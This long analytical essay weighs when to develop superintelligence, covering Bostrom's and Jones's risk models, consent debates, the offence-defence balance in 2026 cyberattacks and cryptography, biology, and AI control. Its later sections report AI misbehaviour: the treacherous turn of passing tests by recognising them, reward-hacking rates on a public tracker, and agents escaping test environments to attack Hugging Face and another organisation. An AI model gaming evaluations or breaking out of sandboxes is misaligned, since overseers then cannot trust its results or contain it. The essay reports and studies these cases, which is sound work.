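This argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If a person who has reached about seventy has already had a full life, the young have the stronger claim, because an early launch might kill them before they reach that age. The best launch date would then be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems less valuable now partly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year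 for excellent health.

Even if the worst off have the most to gain, they may not benefit. In the models, a successful launch lengthens everyone's life, but expensive treatments might reach only some people, or the owners of the AI might keep most of the benefits. If only half the population benefited, the limit in the simplest model would still be high, at about 94%, but those left out would have taken the risk without gaining anything. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading country might gain more than others, but sets the question aside.

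### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, Bostrom assumes that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch superintelligence today. He then drops both assumptions and divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build the system yet, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Phase 2 begins when a full system exists and lasts until people deploy it widely.

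He expects research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system under restrictions and use it to help with their work. This burst might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. Researchers would then have solved the easier problems, so progress would slow to about its earlier rate for several years and eventually almost stop.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even make sense to hurry through Phase 1 to leave time for this pause. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then deploying it slowly.

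A made-up example shows why this could be safer without delaying the launch. Suppose the initial risk is 30%, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year in Phase 1, 60% in the first year of Phase 2, and 10% a year after that.

| Plan | Risk at launch |
|---|---|
| Reach the capability in 5 years and launch at once | 17.7% |
| Reach it in 3 years, pause for 2 years, then launch | 7.9% |
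| Reach it in 3 years, but launch at once because the pause fails | 21.9% |

The second plan more than halves the risk and launches on the same date as the first. But the third plan is the most dangerous, so anyone who hurries through Phase 1 is betting that the pause will happen. In this example, hurrying lowers the expected risk only if the pause has at least a 30% chance of success. Bostrom says the leading developer's advantage is currently only a few months, which would leave it little time to pause alone.

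The example also assumes that hurrying does not make each year of Phase 1 research less productive or the system more dangerous. If superintelligence arrives through many small deployments, there may be no clear moment to stop. Bostrom adds that systems just short of general intelligence could make the world more dangerous, which would be a reason to keep the pause short.

Testing lets people adjust the length of the pause. In Bostrom's model, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails the test equals its risk at that moment.

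By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. The estimate then falls to about 24% if the system passes or rises to about 64% if it fails. People can therefore launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures, which works better than choosing one date in advance.

This model assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. A system capable of Bostrom's "treacherous turn" might recognise the test and behave well, so a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety. As Bostrom notes, testing also helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

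### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Chad Jones uses models of economic growth to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. His models include a social planner who adds up everyone's well-being, and the more detailed model includes people born later, so his approach is not strictly person-affecting.

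In the simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. The risk from running the AI for another year is therefore equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of annual consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth continuing. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and people should shut the AI down immediately.

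People have more to lose by dying as they get richer, so they should eventually stop even at a 1% risk, once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value, which economists measure with the coefficient γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Jones finds that people should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is only 2%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, so these results show how sensitive the decision is to γ and do not estimate the real danger.

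The more detailed model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
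| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit however much people consume. Halving the death rate matters far more, because it raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

This longer life alone accounts for most of the increase to between 25% and 30%. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Adding the death rate raises this to 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it, which makes the longer life worth a third more. A 75% chance of the longer life is therefore as good as the shorter life for certain.

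Jones and Bostrom agree that the case for accepting a large risk depends on advances in medicine. An AI that made people much richer but did not lengthen their lives would justify only a small risk for anyone whose γ is 2 or more. Jones also points out that poor people should be more willing to accept risk from AI for the sake of growth, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

Caring more about future people can make Jones's planner more or less cautious. When Jones lowers the discount rate and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk for γ of 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because every future generation benefits from longer lives.

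This second result depends heavily on treating the choice as now or never. If people could develop the same medicine a century later at much lower risk, launching early would extend the lives of only a few more generations, while extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the risk. Houlden extended the model to include such a delay in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). He corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the new version a pause is best in some cases.

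### What if nobody comes afterwards?

Jones says his models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He adds that many people see the two differently, and that this could justify more caution.

Bostrom's models have the same feature. At the 19% threshold, they rate a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill a random 19% of people and give the rest 1,400 years as equally good. Few would approve of the second launch, which would kill about 1.5 billion people. But anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants and preserve what earlier generations built.

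A reader made a version of this argument in an online discussion of the paper. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, even when the expected deaths are equal. Some people also object to outcomes in which a few suffer so that others benefit. These are good reasons to treat the two launches differently, but also to doubt that average life expectancy should decide the matter.

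*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations and ignoring most of what living people want. Someone can care about humanity's future without holding any theory about the moral claims of people who do not yet exist. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. As Häggström points out, this covers only people alive now.

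Even modest concern for later generations changes the result. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9 in the case with a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress. Their average remaining life would fall from about 910 years to 820, and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Bostrom doubts that the impersonal view describes how governments or voters behave. In the online discussion, he argued that societies spend much more on present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations large debts. Critics answered that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for nuclear waste and the climate. Both sides have a point, since most people seem to value humanity's survival without giving every possible future person the same weight as a living one.

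In the models, extinction is also the only bad result of a launch. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. But survivors might be worse off than if they had died, for example if a few people used the AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Medicine that stopped ageing could make such suffering last for centuries.

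### What happens to the classification?

A person-affecting view cannot move AI from one list to the other, because the classification depends only on total existential risk. But it can change how much the classification matters.

In the earlier example, the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and there is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. A 30-year delay would reduce the total risk of extinction from 50% to about 5%, so AI is clearly a technology to delay. But a person who counts only people now alive would rather launch immediately than wait 30 years, and would prefer a 9-year delay to either. Both views therefore support a delay, but of different lengths.

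Counting only living people also gives strong reasons to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person each year. Someone who accepts a launch risk of 19% because people would die during a delay should therefore be willing to pay a great deal to reduce that risk without delaying.

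### Who should consent to the operation?

A company or government that launched superintelligence would be like a surgeon operating on everyone, and surgeons normally need the patient's consent. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom does not mention consent at all.

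Differences between people strengthen this objection. If someone with 10 years left would launch at a 48% risk and someone with 60 years left only at 13%, no single date suits both, and averaging across them does not show that either has agreed. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Telling them that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic.

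A rule of majority consent also has the drawback of treating waiting as the default, although nobody has voted for the deaths during the wait and people who are already dying cannot wait for a later decision. But people can end a delay whenever they change their minds, while extinction is permanent, which is a good reason to require more agreement to launch than to delay.

Bostrom has defended the paper's narrow scope. When Steven Levy of *Wired* objected that extinction would also prevent anyone else from being born, Bostrom replied that he was asking what would be best for people who already exist, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. In the online discussion, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it is worth studying separately because it might form part of a more plausible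 view.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He explains that nobody fully controls the timing of AI and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that others might draw from the paper. Häggström fears that policymakers will follow the calculations anyway.

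The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's subtitle and abstract, where a careful reader should see it. But the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reads like advice to everyone and leaves out the assumption that makes a short pause look long enough. Someone who also counts future generations could still want to reach the capability quickly, if that allowed more safety work on the real system, but would usually pause much longer before fully deploying it.

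## Has AI so far helped defenders or attackers more?

Arguments for speeding up advanced AI depend on the assumption that it would protect people from other dangers. Attackers and defenders already use AI, so its effects partly test this assumption, although today's systems are much weaker than superintelligence. As of December 2026, the results differ by field. Attackers have gained from AI where computers were badly protected, while cryptographers have so far learned of new weaknesses before any publicly known attack used them. In biology, a randomised trial found that AI gave beginners no clear benefit. AI most clearly helps protect people against storms and cancer, where no attacker can use it too.

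### Why the balance can shift

The offence-defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Scholars often measure it as a ratio of costs. If a country must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this measure treats the ratio as constant. It implies that spending $6 million would be just enough to defeat a neighbour that spends $2 million, but the ratio may change as both sides spend more.

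Suppose a country builds a wall along half its border. An attacker can go round it, so most of the money is wasted. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940. It did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence might have done noticeably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

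They find the same pattern in a model of software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, the defenders find D, and both search at random. The expected number of zero-days is then:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D) / N is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. The table shows this share for a program with 100 flaws.

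| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defenders find | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools for finding flaws to help attackers at first and defenders later, other things being equal. When both sides start out weak, better tools help attackers find many more flaws, while defenders still miss most of them. Once both sides are strong, defenders have found nearly all the flaws. But if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit sooner, so Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect ambiguous.

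The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. But if both sides find 90 flaws and the defenders have repaired only 40, the attacker can still use about 54, more than in any row of the table.

In some conflicts, more spending by both sides never favours the defence. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could ever fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

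### Cyberattacks in 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use autonomous AI tools. Security teams use such tools to test their own defences, but attackers had used them to break into organisations and disrupt their work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited old kinds of weakness, such as easily guessed passwords, but AI could find within minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

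Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports a similar warning from the FBI on 5 December. Since at least October, the FBI had seen campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement in which AI tools did much of the work with little human involvement. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* describes a November FBI alert, which found that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. At that speed, a security team that reviews its alerts once a day would often be too late.

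Some attackers now have more victims than they can handle. When one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, the attackers replied, "We are too busy currently," according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*.

The size of the rise is harder to judge. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* covers a survey of 500 British IT decision-makers by the company Databarracks, in which 25% reported an AI-driven attack, up from 12% in 2025. But victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, and a year of news about AI attacks may have made them quicker to assume so. The NCSC's figures are more carefully compiled, but they stop in August 2026, and the rise it described in November began in September. In the year to August, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating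 a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

Many of the early attacks were clumsy. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that attackers had exposed their own servers and left their instructions to the AI in their malware. In one ransom case, the AI may have invented the payment address, and the attackers had kept no way to recover the victim's data. These mistakes are only partly reassuring, because the victim still loses the data.

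The NCSC also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This finding is the most useful for judging the balance because it means that the attackers had mostly found organisations without good defences, rather than overcoming those defences. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security updates by 2027. It was right about the volume, but many of the attackers in the autumn did not need a missing update.

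This is some comfort to well-run organisations, but not to people who depend on a badly run hospital or water company. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI for defence and those with weak security.

### Flaws that defenders find first

Defenders also use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. Anthropic has offered up to $100 million of free use of its models through Project Glasswing, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in Firefox, which the developers then repaired, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Such repairs protect everyone who installs the update, however skilled the attacker. techUK reports that in a British pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used AI to search government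 code and found hundreds of possible problems.

After a flaw is found, defenders still have to install a fix. Around the end of October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites, and governments and companies rushed to install updates. The flaws could in theory have let an attacker control a web server without a password, according to an Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. An announcement like this helps the sites that update quickly, but attackers also learn from it that the slower ones have a flaw worth looking for.

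Anthropic says that people already struggle to check and repair all the flaws that AI finds. The model's example of a defender who has found 90 flaws but repaired only 40 is therefore realistic. Repairing flaws faster is also risky, because hurried updates can break working systems. TechRadar blames rushed updates for the series of technology failures in November 2026. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked, although the US director of national intelligence attributed one at the National Security Agency (NSA) to hurried repairs.

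Attackers seem to have gained more from AI in the autumn of 2026, at least against organisations with weak security. But the comparison is biased against defenders, because the statistics include successful intrusions but not flaws that were fixed in time.

### Cryptography: from HAWK to the joint statement

In 2026, AI began to test both the new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers and the older encryption that people still use.

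The first result concerned HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how its Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

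The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June, and they withdrew HAWK the day after the results came out. Nobody was using it yet, so no software had to be changed. People had found such flaws in candidate standards before, and one of those candidates could be broken by a laptop in an hour.

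Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and the attack is still far too slow to use. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If other discoveries also take that much longer to check than to make, defenders will have trouble telling real warnings from false ones.

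On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some problems about lattices with many dimensions seem to be hard even for quantum computers. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems.

One of the papers describes a quantum attack on the underlying mathematics that beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the other three papers support the security of "unstructured" lattices, a slower alternative with less regularity for an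 attacker to exploit.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers reviewed the work and concluded that the attack does not threaten the standards at present, but said it was reasonable to expect improvements to it. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to build systems in which one method can quickly replace another. In The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio points out that stopping the move would leave companies with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

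A more worrying announcement came two days later, when the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster because AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in current encryption. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that this was a different discovery from the lattice attack, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Three US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

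In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both now plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

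The new standards do not share these weaknesses. But they include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on the mathematics that the lattice attack concerns, and Anthropic has said it is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run.

### Before and after people rely on it

The HAWK attack helped defenders because it came before anyone depended on HAWK. HAWK's designers lost a promising candidate, but everyone else avoided years of relying on a signature scheme that was weaker than it looked. A weakness in encryption already in use exposes people until they replace it, and can expose them even afterwards.

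Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital needs 4 years to change its encryption, and nobody could break the old encryption for another 25 years. Even records sent on the last day before the change are safe, because they need protection only until year 24. But if AI makes an attack possible after 10 years, a thief who has been copying the records can read everything sent before the change, 10 to 14 years too early. Changing the encryption in 1 year instead of 4 would expose fewer records but could not protect copies the thief already has. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

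This differs from ordinary software repair, where an update usually protects whatever an attacker has not yet taken. Slower progress in AI might have helped here, because the move to better encryption was already under way and needed time.

OpenAI and Anthropic answer that the weaknesses had always existed and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding them. On this view, defenders should look for weaknesses as early as they can so that adversaries don't find them first. The argument is strong if rivals are close behind, but weaker if the discovery needed models that only two or three companies have. In that case, a general slowdown might have left the weakness hidden until people had stopped relying on the old encryption.

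Keeping the method secret helps only until someone steals or rediscovers it. President Trump's administration has moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish replacing their encryption from 2035 to 2030. If an adversary needed two years to find the same weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced their encryption by then, but many government systems might still use the old encryption.

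### Biology

Nobody can count attacks with engineered viruses the way the NCSC counts intrusions, so the best evidence on AI and biological attack comes from experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on tasks in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

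So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have slightly hindered these novices or more than doubled their chance of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, at least on beginners who struggled mainly with the hands-on work.

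Newer models are much more capable, and their developers are more cautious about them. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for new kinds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. These assessments are a company's judgements about its own products and do not measure what people can do in a laboratory, but they are a reason not to apply the trial's result to the models of late 2026.

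AI has also helped defenders, though mostly at the early stages. A team at Oxford used Google DeepMind's AlphaFold to help work out the shape of a malaria protein that a vaccine could target. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues used a neural network to pick out a compound that cleared drug-resistant infections in mice. The Canadian company BlueDot flagged the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, using software that scans news reports. ProMED, a mailing list that human experts edit, had posted about the outbreak a day earlier.

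None of these examples shows that AI could stop a deliberate epidemic. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their condition for a lasting defensive advantage is that defenders can cover every point of attack. For a new virus, that would mean protecting nearly everyone. Even with a vaccine, eradicating smallpox took almost two centuries.

### Protection without an attacker

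AI's benefits are easier to measure when the threat is a natural hazard. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives people about an extra day to prepare or leave. As with asteroids, better protection against hurricanes does not set off an arms race.

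In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI improves detection than that it improves health.

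These are real benefits, but they give little reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Hurricane models and mammogram readers are specialised systems, and people could keep improving them while delaying more general ones. Storms and breast cancer also pose no existential risk.

### From data theft to extinction

How quickly defenders adopt a tool can matter more than the tool itself. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security experts, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Attackers usually find adoption easier, because a criminal can try a new tool immediately, but a hospital may need to test it, pay for it and train its staff. The same AI could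 therefore favour attackers at first and defenders several years later.

Defenders can let some cyberattacks through, because a company can usually restore its data and improve its security after a breach, but they would have to stop every attack that could end humanity. If people attempted such an attack 100 times a year and defenders stopped each attempt with 99% probability, the chance that at least one succeeded in a year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If AI made attempts ten times as common but also improved the defence so that each had only a 0.1% chance of success, the yearly chance would still be about 63%.

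The events of 2025 and 2026 provide no real numbers for that calculation, because nobody has observed an attempt of this kind. They are also little evidence of whether a superintelligence could do what present systems cannot, such as find and repair every important flaw before an attacker acts.

CIR Magazine mentions an early example of a different problem, in which OpenAI disclosed that one of its models carried out a coordinated cyberattack on an organisation by itself while being tested in an environment meant to be isolated. Better passwords and faster updates might help the victim of such an attack, but the developer also has to work out why its model attacked.

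## How does the answer depend on capability and control?

People who disagree about whether to speed up AI often have different systems in mind. Someone could sensibly want software that spots new diseases to arrive as soon as possible, but want a machine that can outwit every government to arrive much later or never. People may also make different assumptions about control, the ability to direct, correct or stop a system. An AI that can find a flaw in a hospital's computers could help the hospital's engineers or a blackmailer, depending on who directs it.

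Control covers both whether the system follows its instructions and who gives them. Most alignment research concerns the first. But an AI that carries out every order perfectly is still dangerous if the orders come from a terrorist, a general planning a coup or a government planning a war.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a very powerful AI ignores its instructions and causes an existential catastrophe. If it follows them, there is a 10% chance that the people in charge use it to seize power permanently, which would also be an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 10% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%. If research cuts the first risk to 1%, the total is still 10.9%. Delaying AI for technical research would therefore remove less than half of the risk, unless people also used the time to decide who should command such a system and how to restrain them.

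### Specialised tools

A specialised tool does one kind of job, such as forecasting hurricanes or predicting a protein's shape. Some of these tools could reduce serious hazards, for example by checking orders for genetic material against known dangerous sequences.

Such tools do not make plans, so their failures are ordinary faults. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A mistake like this can kill patients, but the program cannot stop a hospital from switching it off.

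The larger danger comes from the people who use the tools. In a comment on Beckstead's post, Tomasik wrote that superhuman general AI seemed more likely to reduce than increase other catastrophic risks, but the effect of narrow AI was less clear. More powerful narrow AI might let smaller groups do more destructive things.

The more people who are able to cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is that at least one of them wants to. Suppose one person in ten million wants to cause one. If only 100,000 specialists have the necessary skills, there is about a 1% chance that the group includes such a person. If a tool gives the same skills to 5 million people, the chance rises to about 39%. These figures are too high because they assume that the wish is equally common in both groups and that skill is the only obstacle, but the chance would still rise.

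Making the tool more obedient does not stop people from misusing it, and teaching it to refuse harmful requests helps only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would put most of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters or in checks on people who order biological materials.

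The answer differs between specialised tools. A better hurricane forecast is hard to misuse, but a program that designs proteins could help to make a vaccine or a toxin. Whether to speed up its development depends on who will have it and how good the other defences are.

### Agents near human level

An agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents near human level can do much of a skilled employee's computer work, and one user can run thousands of copies. They could help address almost any hazard that human experts study, but they could also help create it.

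Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AI systems are just short of general intelligence, they are more likely to rise than fall. Such systems might spread the ability to make new bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. The main benefits would be medical and would arrive more slowly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

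This argument about speed is convincing, but it applies to deaths rather than extinction. A war that killed 60 million people in a year would roughly double the number of deaths worldwide that year, but humanity would recover. Even if we count only people now alive, doubling the death rate at this stage shortens the best pause before launch only modestly in Bostrom's model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees an opportunity at about the same stage, arguing that there may be a range of capability in which AI can greatly help with safety work but cannot yet take over. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he says people should try extremely hard to use AI labour in this way. If the range exists, the best time to slow down is when AI reaches it, because a year of work by thousands of capable agents might achieve more than many years by people alone.

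Early results from automating alignment research are encouraging but narrow. In August 2026, Anthropic described a system in which Claude searched the literature for ways to correct a fault, proposed a training method, tried it and kept whatever worked. According to Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, the system improved scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour studied without making the trained models less capable. Each kind had its own benchmark, so the system could easily check its progress, but there is no such benchmark for whether a superintelligence will stay safe.

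Carlsmith's range may also be very narrow, or may not exist. An agent that can solve the hardest problems in alignment might already understand people, computers and its own training well enough to be dangerous. Companies also use AI labour to build stronger AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic because Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If AI speeds up safety research and capability research equally, the world will pass through the range sooner and will have done no more safety research by the end of it.

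Bostrom's concern is a reason to leave this stage quickly, while Carlsmith's hope is a reason to stay. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that AI helpers let researchers remove 30% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 14%, which is worthwhile if the chance of extinction from other causes during that year is below about 7%. After five years the risk is 3.4%. A sixth year would remove only about one more percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction from other causes that year is below about 1%. If the AI helpers are not much use and research removes only 5% of the remaining risk each year, even the first year of waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1.2%.

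### How well do present agents behave?

Carlsmith's plan needs agents that do the work honestly. One way to test this is to measure reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task.

On 1 December the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes such a test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The gap suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

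Even the lowest rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get many chances a day to cheat in ordinary work. If an agent has 100 such chances a day and takes 0.8% of them, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. Chances to cheat may be rarer in real work than in tests designed to create them, but a large company might run thousands of agents.

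Cheating can also do serious harm. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉* from IT之家. Agents can do this without hating anyone if their tendency to pursue a high score is strong enough.

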